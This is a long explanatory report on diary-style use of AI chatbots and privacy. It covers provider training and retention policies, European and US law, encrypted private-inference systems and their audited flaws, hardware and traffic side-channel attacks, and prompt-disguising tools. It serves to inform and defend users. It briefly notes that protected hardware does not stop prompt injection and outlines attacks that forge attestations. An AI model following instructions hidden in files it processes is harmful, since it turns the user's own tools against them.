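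Researchers who reviewed the policies of six companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) concluded that all six appeared to train on chats by default. The finding is weakest for Amazon, whose written policies did not mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice in its chatbot. Only Microsoft described removing particular kinds of personal information, such as names and phone numbers, from chats before training.

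OpenAI and Anthropic both now keep saved chats until the user deletes them, although the paper lists OpenAI as keeping chats indefinitely and Anthropic as not doing so. For a diarist who never deletes anything, retention is much the same at both companies.

In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, Christakis (2026), a law professor in Grenoble, compared ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek using policies, help pages, settings screens and company announcements he collected between 1 and 23 February 2026. Where these were unclear, he reported that as a finding instead of guessing. He found that all five companies allow people to read some chats, but only Google plainly warns users about it: "Please don't enter confidential information in your conversations".

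The table below combines these studies with newer help pages. The ChatGPT and Claude columns rely mainly on OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, and on Anthropic's *Use incognito chats* and its page on storage. The other three columns describe the rules as of February 2026, except for Gemini's 18-month period and business terms, which come from King and colleagues.

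| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini | Grok | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training by default | Yes | Yes | Yes, while "Keep Activity" is on | Yes | Allowed, but default unclear |
| Saved chats | Kept until deleted | Kept until deleted | 18 months, adjustable | – | – |
| After deletion | Up to 30 days, unless already de-identified | Up to 30 days, unless flagged | Reviewed copies stay up to 3 years | About 30 days | – |
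| Human review | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Temporary chats | No training; up to 30 days | No training; 30 days | No training; up to 72 hours | No training; about 30 days | – |
| Business accounts | No training by default | No training by default | Typically no training | – | – |

(A dash means that the sources above give no clear answer. Court orders can override any of these periods, as one did for ChatGPT in 2025.)

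### What the settings leave out

Gemini's "Keep Activity" setting controls both chat history and training, so someone who wants to reread last month's journal entries has to let Google train on them. ChatGPT and Claude let users keep their history with training off. Christakis recommends that every company separate the two controls.

Grok users can opt out of training in their settings, but giving a thumbs up or down overrides that choice for the conversation, as in ChatGPT. X's help page mentions this, but the settings screen doesn't. Since January 2026, X's terms of service have also given the company a licence to use prompts and replies "for any purpose", including training, which Christakis thinks may make the opt-out less effective. DeepSeek's policy mentions a right to opt out of training but doesn't clearly explain how.

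Temporary chats are the simplest protection on offer, but OpenAI's have become more complicated. InternetUA's *ChatGPT вас не забув* (2026) reports that since late August 2026, ChatGPT users can let a temporary chat draw on stored memories or save it afterwards as a regular chat. Once they save it, their usual training setting applies. Temporary chats don't use memories by default, although Notebookcheck notes that ChatGPT's safety features may still draw on earlier conversations in rare, high-risk situations.

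OpenAI lets users lock chosen chats with a PIN, which keeps them out of the visible history and search. This would help against a partner who picks up the phone, but it doesn't change how OpenAI stores the chats or whether it trains on them, according to *ChatGPT now lets you lock private chats with a PIN* (Tronco, 2026). A user who forgets the PIN could also permanently lose any journal entries in the locked chats.

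Business accounts usually have better terms on training than consumer accounts, which King and colleagues describe as a two-tier system. But they also give employers more access to what employees write. On Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, the account's owners can export incognito chats, even though these don't appear in the employee's chat history. An employer could therefore read what an employee wrote in an incognito chat about a panic attack.

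### What reviewers see

Even after a company detaches a chat from the user's account, the text can reveal who wrote it. King and colleagues cite reporters who interviewed contract workers reviewing chats for Meta. The workers said they routinely saw identifiable information, and the reporters identified at least one person from the material they received. This evidence comes from a product in use, but it doesn't show how often reviewers recognise someone or misuse what they read.

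Reviewed Gemini chats are the hardest to delete. Google keeps copies of them for up to three years, even if the user deletes the original. Users can't find out whether a reviewer has read a particular chat, so they don't know whether a copy exists.

Christakis proposes a "Sealed Mode" for sensitive subjects such as health. The company would not train on these chats, use them for adverts or pick them at random for review. It would keep them only briefly, and staff could open one only for a serious, recorded reason. The chatbot would refuse requests on other subjects, to discourage people from using the mode to hide abuse.

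That restriction would make the mode awkward for a diary. The entry about Dana begins with a friend's marriage and moves on to a panic attack. A mode limited to health and wellbeing might accept the panic attack but refuse the news about Dana, which is the part someone asked the diarist to keep secret.

### Whether a model could repeat a diary

People who object to training often fear that a model will repeat their words to a stranger, and models can memorise text. Christakis describes an experiment by researchers at Stanford and Yale in which Gemini 2.5 reproduced 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3%. The researchers typically gave the model a short passage from a book and had it continue, sometimes over many attempts.

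A private diary is much harder to extract from a model than a famous novel, because a diary entry probably appears in the training data only once, while the novel may appear many times in copies and quotations. Removing duplicates from training data reduces memorisation but doesn't eliminate it. An outsider would also usually need some of the diary's wording to start from. Google tested its Gemini 2 models and found no personal information in the outputs it classified as memorised. Christakis concludes that documented cases of mainstream chatbots revealing identifiable private chats appear limited.

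No provider guarantees that a model trained on private conversations won't repeat parts of them, and the risk is greater for a very distinctive passage that someone pastes into many chats. But for most diarists, the stored copy is probably the bigger danger, because a thief, a court or a buyer of the company can read it without having to extract it from a model.

### Legal bases in Europe

Under the GDPR, a company may need a separate legal basis for each use of a diary entry. It can rely on its contract with the user to generate a reply, because it can't supply the service without processing the entry. Training isn't necessary for that reply, so companies tend to rely on consent or legitimate interests instead. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, accepted in December 2024 that legitimate interests can justify developing an AI model. The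 company has to show that it needs the data and that its interests aren't overridden by the interests and rights of the people whose data it uses.

In 2019, the EU's highest court ruled in a case about the website company Planet49 that consent has to be an active choice, so a box ticked in advance doesn't count. A training switch that is on by default wouldn't count as consent for the same reason. A European company could still use one if it relied on legitimate interests instead of consent and let people use the switch to object.

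Consent to the use of special-category data, such as health data, has to be explicit, meaning that the person expressly agrees to a specific use. For example, a company might ask users to confirm that it may train on what they write about their health. The training switches that Christakis describes cover ordinary chats of every kind, so it is doubtful that turning one on gives explicit consent to training on a message about a panic attack.

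The diarist also can't consent for anyone else. If Dana's secret had been a pregnancy, only Dana could have given explicit consent for a company to use that information.

Providers also can't solve the problem by telling people not to write about sensitive things. A European Data Protection Board task force on ChatGPT concluded in 2024 that a company may not use its terms to shift its legal responsibility to users. Christakis applies this to Gemini's warning about confidential information. He welcomes the warning as honest, but Google must still comply with the law when it handles whatever people type.

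### Seeing and erasing the data

The GDPR lets people ask a company for a copy of their personal data and ask how the company uses the data, who receives it, and how long the company keeps it. They can also ask the company to erase the data. The company normally has a month to respond, or up to three months for complicated requests. It can refuse to erase data that it needs for a legal claim or has a legal duty to keep.

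De-identified copies are harder to get erased. If a company can show that it no longer knows whose data it holds, it generally doesn't have to find and erase a person's copies unless that person supplies details that make this possible. A diarist could in principle send Google a few distinctive sentences from an entry and ask it to search the reviewed chats, but few people would know that such a copy might exist.

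### The fine against Replika's maker

Replika, made by the San Francisco company Luka, is a chatbot that people use as a friend or romantic partner. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. In April 2025, the Garante fined Luka €5 million.

The Garante found that when it intervened in 2023, Luka had not properly identified a legal basis for processing users' data and its privacy policy was inadequate. Luka claimed to exclude minors but had no way of checking users' ages, and the Garante considered the age checks it added later deficient.

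These failures concern basic questions that a person confiding in Replika would want answered, such as what the company uses the conversations for and what entitles it to use them. The decision did not depend on a leak or on proof that someone had misused a particular user's secrets. European regulators can act before such harm occurs, although in this case more than two years passed between the first order and the fine.

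When the Garante announced the fine in May 2025, it opened a separate investigation into how Luka trained the model behind Replika. It asked what types of data Luka used, how Luka assessed the risks and whether it anonymised the data. These questions are more relevant to the dispute over training on diaries than the ones the Garante decided when it issued the fine.

### Why US health-privacy law rarely applies

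The main US federal law on health privacy, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), covers information held by health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, and companies that handle records for them. It usually protects a therapist's notes about a diarist's panic attack. It usually doesn't protect the same account typed into ChatGPT or a journaling app, because the company is not providing care or working for someone who does. HIPAA could cover a chatbot that a hospital offers its patients.

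The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, including broken privacy promises. In 2023, it accused the online therapy company BetterHelp of promising to keep people's health information private and then sharing it with Facebook, Snapchat and others for advertising. BetterHelp settled for $7.8 million and agreed to stop sharing health data for advertising.

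King and colleagues count three cases in which the FTC made companies delete personal information and the AI systems they had trained on it. As of their 2025 paper, the FTC had taken no such action against a major developer of language models. In September 2025, it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how their companion chatbots work and how the companies use what people tell the chatbots. The FTC requested this information without accusing any of the companies of breaking the law.

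A rule against deception protects users most when a company has made strong privacy promises. If a provider openly reserves the right to train on diaries and then does so, the FTC has less basis to object. The protection from the bankruptcy rule on selling customers' data also depends on what the company promised.

The FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule also requires some apps that HIPAA doesn't cover to tell users if someone obtains their health records without permission. Sharing records without the user's approval can count as a breach. The rule might cover a journaling app that combines a person's entries with data from a sleep tracker, but probably not every app in which someone mentions an illness.

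### State laws

California's privacy law gives residents the right to see, correct and delete their personal information, to stop companies from selling it, and to limit how companies use sensitive details. It also bars companies from punishing people who use these rights. King and colleagues consider it the broadest privacy law in the United States, but it doesn't stop companies from collecting personal data. By 2025, 19 other states had passed consumer privacy laws.

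Washington State's My Health My Data Act, in force since 2024, was written to protect health data that HIPAA doesn't cover. A company needs consent to collect more health data than it needs to provide the service a person asked for. The law covers mental health data and health information that a company infers from other data, and people can sue under it. An AI service could argue that it doesn't need consent to collect a diary entry because it needs the entry to write a reply, but that argument is weaker for using the entry to train a model.

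Anthropic has a separate health-data policy for users in states with laws on such data, but describes it as applying to people who connect outside health apps to Claude. OpenAI similarly promises not to use data from connected health accounts for adverts. Neither commitment clearly covers a person who simply writes about a panic attack, although a state's law might.

### Journaling apps

An AI journaling app is not necessarily safer than a general chatbot, even though it is made for private writing. If it passes entries to another company's model, as Chat & Ask AI does, two companies hold the text under different rules, and a promise never to train on a journal may cover only one of them.

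When a journaling app sends entries to a model company, the terms that cover them are often better for privacy than the model company's consumer terms. Anthropic normally deletes text it receives from other companies' software within 30 days, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, and its 2025 training change did not apply to these customers. But the app's developer presumably keeps the journal for as long as the user wants to read it. The developer's policy determines whether its staff can open entries, whether it shares them and what happens to them if someone buys the business.

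Some business customers have agreements under which the model company stores nothing. A journaling app with such an agreement could promise users "zero retention", but would need to watch for changes. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) says that since 9 June 2026 the company has kept text sent to its most capable models for 30 days, even for customers with these agreements. An app that had made the promise would have to avoid those models or stop making it.

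Anthropic's reason for keeping data for 30 days is that it can detect some attacks only by comparing many requests. For example, someone might send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden question, each of which looks harmless alone. OpenAI responded in August by previewing a system that it said would check for misuse without keeping customers' data. A day later, Anthropic said that customers could store the 30 days of data in their own cloud accounts, according to *OpenAI官宣：你的数据一字不留！Anthropic隔天松口：你可以自己保管* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Both offers were for businesses, so a person who keeps a journal in ChatGPT or Claude can't sign up for either.

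### Which promises outsiders can check

Christakis, like King and colleagues, compared what companies say they do. The researchers could not see what happens on the companies' servers, and users can check only a little more.

In September 2026, users on the forum Hacker News reported that ChatGPT's training switch had turned back on after an app update or a change of plan, according to The AI Downside's *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026). Several Europeans said that theirs had stayed off. OpenAI says it respects people's choices, and nobody has confirmed the reports. A worried user can take a dated screenshot of the setting and check it again after each update. The screenshot would show how the switch was set, but not whether OpenAI trained on a particular chat.

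Researchers can also record what a website sends to other companies. Jazlan and colleagues did this and found three services passing prompts to Microsoft Clarity. Dash and colleagues used people's legal right to see their data to study what ChatGPT had saved about them. But the company does the search and chooses what to hand over, so a chat missing from its response doesn't prove that every copy has been deleted.

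Ordinary users mostly have to trust that a company deletes conversations from its internal systems, removes identifying details and limits staff access, because they can't demand records of these practices as a regulator or court can.

When Anthropic keeps text from some of its business customers under its June 2026 rule, it records every instance of human access in a log that reviewers cannot alter, and eligible organisations can get their own audit logs. Christakis recommends something similar for consumers, either a notice when a chat goes to a human reviewer or a record users can consult. Either would at least let the diarist find out whether anyone at the company had read about Dana.

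## Running the model where the operator cannot read the text

A log of who has opened a chat is useful only if the company keeps it honestly. Some services try to make trust in the company unnecessary by running the model on hardware that hides the text from the company. Examples include Confer, a chatbot from Moxie Marlinspike, co-founder of the encrypted messaging app Signal, and Private Cloud Compute (PCC), the server system Apple uses when an AI request is too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac.

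Marlinspike gave his reasons in the essay "Confessions to a data lake". A data lake is a large store of data that a company pools for later analysis. He argues that people confess to a chatbot because the chat window looks like a private conversation, while the system behind it collects what they write. According to *Signal creator Moxie Marlinspike wants to do for AI what he did*, a January 2026 report on Confer, he contrasts this with web search, where people type a few keywords and get links back. *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’* (Constantin, 2026) reports a later interview in which he called a chatbot "a huge group chat with many, many more people".

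Marlinspike is right that the chat window doesn't show who could read a conversation, though his comparison to a group chat is an exaggeration if it implies that many people read each one. Staff at the big providers read only some conversations.

### One entry, step by step

Encryption normally ends at the provider's server. Confer and PCC extend it into a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor designed so that even the machine's operator cannot read what runs inside it. Typical server processors encrypt whatever the protected program puts in memory, so an administrator who copied the memory would get scrambled data.

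Suppose the diarist tries to send the entry about Dana to such a service. Before the text leaves the phone, the server must prove which software it is running. Its processor calculates a "measurement" of the software, a long number that changes if anyone alters the program, and signs it with the chip's secret key. This signed statement is called a remote attestation. The phone checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the measurement matches an approved version. If either check fails, the phone sends nothing.

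The phone then encrypts the entry so that only the protected hardware can decrypt it. The company's other machines, such as those that route requests to available servers, pass the entry along but cannot read it.

The protected hardware decrypts the entry so that the model can process it. Some techniques can compute on text that stays encrypted throughout, but a passage Schneier quotes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* describes them as expensive and esoteric. Protected hardware is much faster. In *Mind the Trust Gap*, Biderman, Narayan and Ré (2025) built a chat system with much the same steps on an NVIDIA H100, a chip used to run large models, and found that the added delay was negligible once the model was large enough.

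The server encrypts the reply and sends it back. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* promises that the server then deletes the entry and keeps nothing from it. The servers have no general logging system and no remote login through which staff could view the data. Each server discards the encryption key for its disk whenever it restarts, so anything left there by mistake becomes unreadable.

PCC also hides who sent the entry. The request passes through another company's relay, which conceals the phone's IP address, and it carries a single-use credential that shows the request is valid without identifying the user.

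### What published software adds

An attestation proves that a server is running a particular program, but that program could still save every diary. Outsiders therefore need to be able to examine the program.

Apple publishes the finished software for every version of PCC and records each version's measurement in a public log. Nobody can remove an entry from the log undetected, and Apple's devices won't send data to a server whose measurement isn't listed. If Apple changed the software to copy people's requests, by choice or under a court order, it would have to list the altered version where researchers could find it, which is a check that a privacy policy doesn't provide.

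Outside inspection of this software has gaps. Apple may take up to 90 days to publish the software after listing a version, so a harmful version could run for weeks before outsiders examined it. Apple also publishes only part of the source code, the form that programmers write and can read most easily. Confer is open source, but outsiders still have to confirm that the published code produces the program on the server.

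A flaw in PCC shows both the value and the limits of publication. A researcher at the security company Sentry found it by running PCC's software in a test environment that Apple provides. A function that should have checked part of a server's configuration was empty. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that an attacker who supplied a malicious configuration could plant files as the server started up and redirect its internal reports to another machine. Apple paid the researcher $150,000.

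MITRE's official record, *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), rates the flaw as medium severity and lists no known exploitation as of May, by which time Apple had fixed it. The record lists every earlier version of the software as affected, so the flaw may have been open to inspection for a long time before anyone reported it.

Meta had a similar system for WhatsApp audited before launch. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes 28 problems, eight of them serious. In one case, the server loaded some settings after the processor had taken its measurement. A malicious employee could have used those settings to load a program that copied every message, and users' phones would still have accepted the attestation.

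Another problem was that attestations did not expire. Someone who broke into one server once could have saved its attestation and keys, set up a fake server anywhere, and collected messages from people whose phones accepted it as genuine. Meta fixed this by including a fresh random number from the user's device in each attestation.

Before launch, Meta fully resolved 16 of the 28 problems, partly resolved four, and left eight minor ones unresolved. Trail of Bits concluded that the problems came from how Meta had built the system, not from the idea of a TEE, but warned that other companies were likely to make the same mistakes. A service that advertises a TEE therefore deserves less trust if it has had no outside audit.

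### How the services differ

Confer and PCC share the same basic protection but suit different uses:

| | Confer | Private Cloud Compute |
|---|---|---|
| How people use it | A separate chatbot | Siri and other Apple Intelligence features |
| After the reply | Keeps the chat history, encrypted | Keeps nothing on the server |
| Who makes the protected hardware | Other companies | Apple, or Intel, NVIDIA and Google |
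| What outsiders can examine | Source code | Finished software, a public log and some source code |

Confer is closer to a journal because it stores old conversations in a form that, according to Marlinspike, only the user can read. If a court ordered Confer to hand over a user's chats, Confer should have only encrypted text to give. With PCC, there should be nothing to hand over, although the device or an app on it may keep its own copy.

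PCC originally ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that the most demanding requests would also run on Google's servers, with Intel processors and NVIDIA graphics chips. The announcement accompanied a new version of Siri that uses a custom Gemini model, as Stan (2026) reported in *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC*. Apple still controls the software, and its devices trust only versions it has approved. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections on Google's servers over the summer of 2026.

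Google has its own system, Private AI Compute, for running Gemini models on sensitive data. Until now, it has erased everything at the end of each task. In September, Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced a memory that would work across a user's devices. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users*, the keys would exist only on those devices, so Google could not read the stored data. This would be a marked improvement on ChatGPT's memory, which OpenAI can read. But Google presented its examples as possibilities, not as available features.

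Meta uses its system, Private Processing, for optional WhatsApp features such as message summaries, and for Incognito Chat, a text-only mode for talking to Meta AI described in *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026). Ordinary Meta AI chats lack this protection, so someone who opens one by mistake is back under the rules that let Meta use conversations to choose adverts. Marlinspike is also helping to encrypt Meta AI, according to a news report discussed in the forum thread *Signal’s Creator Is Helping Encrypt Meta AI*. One participant in the thread expected Meta to go on collecting data about who uses the service and when.

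Marlinspike said in the interview that Claude and ChatGPT "are not operating private services", although he thinks their makers could build such services. In June 2025, Anthropic published a paper with the security company Pattern Labs on how to run a model so that the operator cannot read the text, and what could go wrong.

### What the provider can no longer check

A provider that can't read conversations also can't scan them for danger or send them to staff for review. Marlinspike considers this an advantage. He says current safety monitoring scores everything people do for "badness" and passes the worst cases to human reviewers. He calls the result the largest and most efficient surveillance machinery in history. He wants AI companies to monitor their models instead of their users, with narrow models that each look for one kind of bad behaviour in the general ones.

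Marlinspike's proposal to monitor models would catch a model that tends to encourage delusions or help with crimes, but it would miss a person who plans an attack while chatting with a well-behaved model. OpenAI says it notifies the police in that case.

Private services can still have some safeguards. Software inside the protected hardware could check an entry for signs of suicidal thoughts and show a crisis line number without telling anyone. But if it also alerted staff, the service would no longer be private in the sense that Marlinspike promises. Hiding an entry about a panic attack from staff has almost no downside for the diarist. The risk is mainly to the potential victims of people who would otherwise have been reported.

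TEEs also don't stop prompt injection. Attestation only confirms that the right software is running, and this software may still follow instructions hidden in a file.

### Attacks on the protected hardware

Unlike Signal's encryption, which relies on mathematics that nobody is known to have broken, a TEE relies on a chip. Schneier's post describes protected hardware as separating the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it. A Confer user therefore has to trust a chip maker, but no longer has to trust Confer with the text. PCC runs on Apple's own chips, so Apple fills both roles, and it also makes the phone that checks the attestation.

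In 2025, researchers published two attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that require physical access to a server. Both place a small device called an interposer between the server's memory and its slot. Researchers had previously estimated that such equipment cost around $170,000, but TEE.fail built it from cheap off-the-shelf electronics.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both attacks to the way current server chips encrypt memory. The encrypted version of a piece of data depends on three things:

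*C = E(K, a, m)*

Here *K* is the chip's secret key, *a* is the address in memory and *m* is the data. The key stays the same, so writing the same data to the same address always produces the same scrambled text *C*. An attacker who sees *C* twice learns that the data has repeated, but not what it is. While the chip is signing something, the intermediate values it writes to memory depend on its signing key, so the pattern of repeats can reveal that key. TEE.fail watches for such patterns. Battering RAM makes several addresses lead to the same place in memory and uses the overlap to extract secrets.

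The most valuable secret is the key that signs attestations. An attacker who has it can run any software on an unprotected machine and sign a statement that the machine is secure. A phone that trusts the statement would then encrypt the diary entry so that the attacker could decrypt it. The TEE.fail team forged an Intel attestation that passed at the highest trust level in about 15 minutes, according to the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. They also used stolen keys to pass NVIDIA's check while running work on an unprotected graphics chip.

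SC Media reported that Intel and AMD do not plan to fix this, and that both consider physical attacks outside what their chips are meant to resist. A proper fix would require new hardware that encrypts the same data differently each time. Intel once sold consumer chips that did this, but discontinued them partly because the method was slow.

An attacker needs to get to the server, so a thief who wants one person's diary would find it far easier to steal the phone. Data centre operators, and governments that can compel or infiltrate them, are best placed to carry out the attack, and they are among those a TEE is supposed to keep out.

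Providers can make the attack harder. Meta limits which processors its system trusts, so a key stolen from another server should not be enough. On Google's servers, PCC uses some of the technology that TEE.fail broke. But Apple keeps a public record of every machine in the system and requires proof from at least two independent manufacturers for the most sensitive parts, so an attacker with a stolen Intel key would still need to defeat another manufacturer's check.

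Apple also tries to make physical attacks on its servers unrewarding. It photographs components in high resolution during manufacture, fits each server with a tamper switch and hides users' identities from the machines that assign requests. An attacker who took over one server could not direct a chosen person's requests to it. If one of 1,000 servers were compromised and requests were assigned at random, someone who sent one entry a day for a year would have about a 31% chance of at least one reaching that server. The attacker would also receive other people's requests at random, and would have to work out from the text who had written each one.

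*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a way to extract a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan server processors using only software, without visiting the data centre. AMD derives a chip's attestation keys from this secret, so whoever has it could make an old, vulnerable machine appear to have the latest security updates. WhatsApp's check on AMD's updates would not detect this. Milan is an older generation, and a provider can refuse to use it, but the phone's owner has no practical way to judge which chips are safe.

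### Guessing the topic from encrypted traffic

Someone watching the network can sometimes learn the subject of a chat without breaking the encryption. Encryption hides the words of a reply but not the size and timing of the packets that carry it. Chatbots usually send a reply in small pieces as the model produces it, so the sizes and timing form a pattern that depends partly on the words. An internet provider or the owner of a café's wifi could record that pattern and compare it with those of other chats.

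Weiss and colleagues demonstrated this in *What Was Your Prompt?* (2024). They used only the lengths of the pieces to accurately reconstruct 29% of chatbots' replies and infer the topic of 55%. Some providers responded by adding random padding or sending several pieces together.

In *Whisper Leak* (2025), McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft were still able to train software to distinguish questions about the legality of money laundering from ordinary questions, using packet sizes and timing. They tested 28 models and often scored above 98% on a measure that rewards finding the target conversations without raising false alarms.

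In real surveillance, conversations about a sensitive topic would be rare, so the researchers also estimated performance with 10,000 ordinary conversations for every one about money laundering. For many models, the software could find 5–20% of the target conversations with no false alarms. A government using it would miss most of the people asking about the subject but could be confident about those it identified.

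OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral responded by adding random text of varying length to their models' streamed replies. The paper tested this kind of padding, as well as grouping pieces of a reply together and inserting fake packets. Each defence weakened the attack, but none stopped it completely.

The experiment tested for one narrow topic, and an entry that moves from a friend's marriage to a panic attack might be harder to classify. An observer who only wanted to know whether someone was asking about abortion or suicide would find this easier. Protected hardware doesn't remove this risk, because the packets still cross the same network. Apple's relay hides the phone's address from PCC's servers, but not from whoever runs the wifi.

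### A model on the user's own device

If the model runs on the diarist's phone or laptop, the entry doesn't have to leave the device. There is no server to attest, no reply to intercept and no provider that could train on the text, keep it, sell it or receive a court order for it. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026, *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*) find AI features less concerning when they run entirely on the device. Apple likewise acknowledges that on-device processing has advantages, including that data scattered across millions of phones offers no central target.

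These benefits depend on the app working entirely offline. An app could run a local model and still upload a backup of the journal or send usage data to its developer. Turning on flight mode tests whether the model can reply without a connection, but the app could still upload data once it reconnects.

The device remains exposed. Malware that can read the screen or the app's files can copy the entry, and so can a partner who knows the passcode. Police can seize a laptop, as the FBI did with the devices that held Bradley Heppner's exchanges with Claude, and a court can order the diarist to hand over a journal. These risks also apply to Confer, because the user has to be able to read the chat. If the user opens Confer in a web browser, an extension like those that copied people's ChatGPT conversations could copy the chat, however secure the server was. A local model also leaves the user responsible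 for backups, so someone who loses their phone could lose their journal too.

Local models are less capable, mainly because phones and laptops have limited memory. A model contains billions of numbers called parameters, which developers often shrink to four bits each. A model with 8 billion parameters then takes up about 4 GB, which a recent phone can barely fit alongside its other apps. One with 500 billion would need about 250 GB, far more than a phone or an ordinary laptop has. The model also needs memory for the text it is processing, which becomes a problem if someone wants it to consider a whole year of journal entries at once.

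Apple's newest models in 2026 range from small ones on the device to large ones on servers. Apple reserves complex reasoning and tasks that involve using other software for the servers, which suggests the limits of local models. People who want to keep everything local can use ready-made apps. Anderson (2026), in *A Chatbot With Privacy in Mind*, reviewed one called Private LLM, which runs free models offline on Apple devices, and thought it a good tool for privacy despite its limitations.

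Responding to a diary probably takes a less capable model than the hardest tasks do. A small model can summarise a week of entries or respond sympathetically to a panic attack on a tram. But it is more likely than a larger one to get medical facts wrong or lose track of who is who in a long account, and nobody monitors its replies for bad advice. Someone who wants a better answer than the phone can give could still use the small model to remove Dana's name from the entry before sending it to a larger one.

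## Removing or disguising personal details before sending

A diarist can also remove or disguise personal details in an entry before sending it, by hand or with a tool. This works with any chatbot and doesn't require the provider's cooperation. But the model can only use what the provider receives, so hiding a detail from the provider usually means hiding it from the model too.

Here is the entry about Dana, rewritten in three ways:

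| Rewrite | Text sent | What it still reveals | Help it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names removed | [Name 1] told me she's leaving [Name 2] and made me swear not to tell anyone. Had a panic attack on the tram home, the second this month. Why do other people's problems do this to me? | Everything but the names | Almost none |
| Details generalised | A friend told me something upsetting in confidence. I got very anxious on the way home, and it's happened before. Why do other people's problems do this to me? | The writer gets anxious and is keeping a friend's secret | Advice on panic attacks, and on whether two in a month is a reason to see a doctor |
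| Asked in the abstract | Why do some people get anxious after hearing about a friend's problems, and what helps? | Someone using this account is interested in anxiety | Any response to the writer's own situation |

Redacting the names mainly protects Dana, since the provider already has the diarist's name from the account. Generalising protects Dana much better because the text no longer mentions her marriage. The abstract question also gives the diarist some protection, because it could come from a student writing an essay. That protection weakens if the same account asks a similar question every week.

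### How PromptPET disguises a prompt

*PromptPET* (Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that makes such changes automatically on the user's own computer. The paper assumes an "honest but curious" provider, which answers properly but also builds a profile of the user from each prompt, for instance to target adverts. The profile follows a list of audience categories used by the advertising industry, with 656 types of fact about people's demographics and interests.

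A local language model finds the phrases in a prompt that reveal any of these facts. It scores each phrase from 0 to 1 for how much a good answer depends on it, and the program then chooses one of four actions. In the paper's example, a 35-year-old in Mountain View who has recently been diagnosed with depression asks for a therapist nearby. The table shows what each action does to that prompt, and its average scores when the researchers applied it to every phrase the model found in their test prompts:

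| Action | Example | Privacy (0–1) | Usefulness (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.21 | 0.90 |
| Redact | "35 years old" becomes "[REDACTED]" | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Generalise | "depression" becomes "[Health]" | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Replace | "Mountain View" becomes "Palo Alto" | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Add noise | The prompt asks about a therapist and, separately, a dentist | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| PromptPET's mixture | All four | 0.78 | 0.75 |

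A new approach adds noise by sending a decoy question along with the user's real one. The chatbot answers both, and the program deletes the decoy's answer before the user sees it. The program recovered the right answer in 97.6% of cases.

The researchers had a model write rules for which action suits which phrase, test them on sample prompts and revise them over 20 rounds. The final rules assign noise to 84.8% of phrases. One rule is to delete words for relatives in first-person confessions and family troubles.

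For the privacy score, GPT-4.1 acted as the provider and inferred a profile from each prompt before and after the changes. The score is higher when the second profile reveals less of the first. The usefulness score compares the chatbot's replies to the two prompts. Half of it measures how similar the replies are in overall meaning, and half measures how many of the original reply's claims also appear in the new reply.

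PromptPET did much better than two earlier automatic methods. One rewrites details that don't belong in the request. It scored 0.55 for privacy and 0.61 for usefulness, while PromptPET scored 0.81 for usefulness at the same level of privacy. The other uses a model to choose what to keep, remove or generalise, and never scored above 0.30 for privacy. PromptPET had an advantage because neither earlier method was designed to hide so many types of fact.

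PromptPET's success depends almost entirely on noise. Noise alone scored above 0.5 on both measures for 73.7% of prompts, compared with 73.8% for the full system. But noise leaves the true detail in the prompt. The privacy score averages that detail with any decoys in the same category, so a profile that lists the truth beside a very different decoy can count as revealing nothing. That may be reasonable for advertising, where a muddled profile is worth less, but it would not reassure a diarist worried about a thief or a court, because either could still read the word "therapist" in the prompt.

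Noise also seems poorly suited to journals. PromptPET picks decoys at random, so a provider comparing a year of entries would see the panic attacks recur while the decoys changed. Yang and colleagues exclude this kind of comparison, arguing that a provider that deliberately undid the disguise would risk legal trouble. They also tested only the opening message of each conversation.

Researchers tested the program PromptPET on 2,182 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real chats, but not with users. PromptPET altered about three phrases in each prompt, yet in 17.5% of prompts GPT-4.1 could still recover most of the profile from the surrounding context. The program also added a typical delay of 11.6 seconds.

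### Attribution Shield and its 94%

Attribution Shield, which Dash and colleagues proposed after auditing ChatGPT's memory, rewrites a personal message as a general question. For example, it turns "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" The provider still learns the topic, but the text no longer states that the user smokes.

The paper reports that over 94% of the rewritten queries "prevent attribution". This figure comes from about 36 queries. The team showed GPT-4o each query beside its rewrite and asked which one tied the user less to personal actions. It chose the rewrite in 94.4% of cases, or about 34 out of 36. (A second version of the tool, which learned from a few examples in its instructions, scored 100%.)

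The test therefore shows that the rewrites were usually better than the originals, not that they prevent attribution. A question about quitting cannabis sent from a named account still strongly suggests that the account holder uses it. The paper also does not report testing whether ChatGPT would have saved a memory from the rewritten queries.

To check whether the answers were still useful, the team compared ChatGPT's replies to the original and rewritten queries. Software converted each reply into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculated the cosine similarity between two lists, *a* and *b*:

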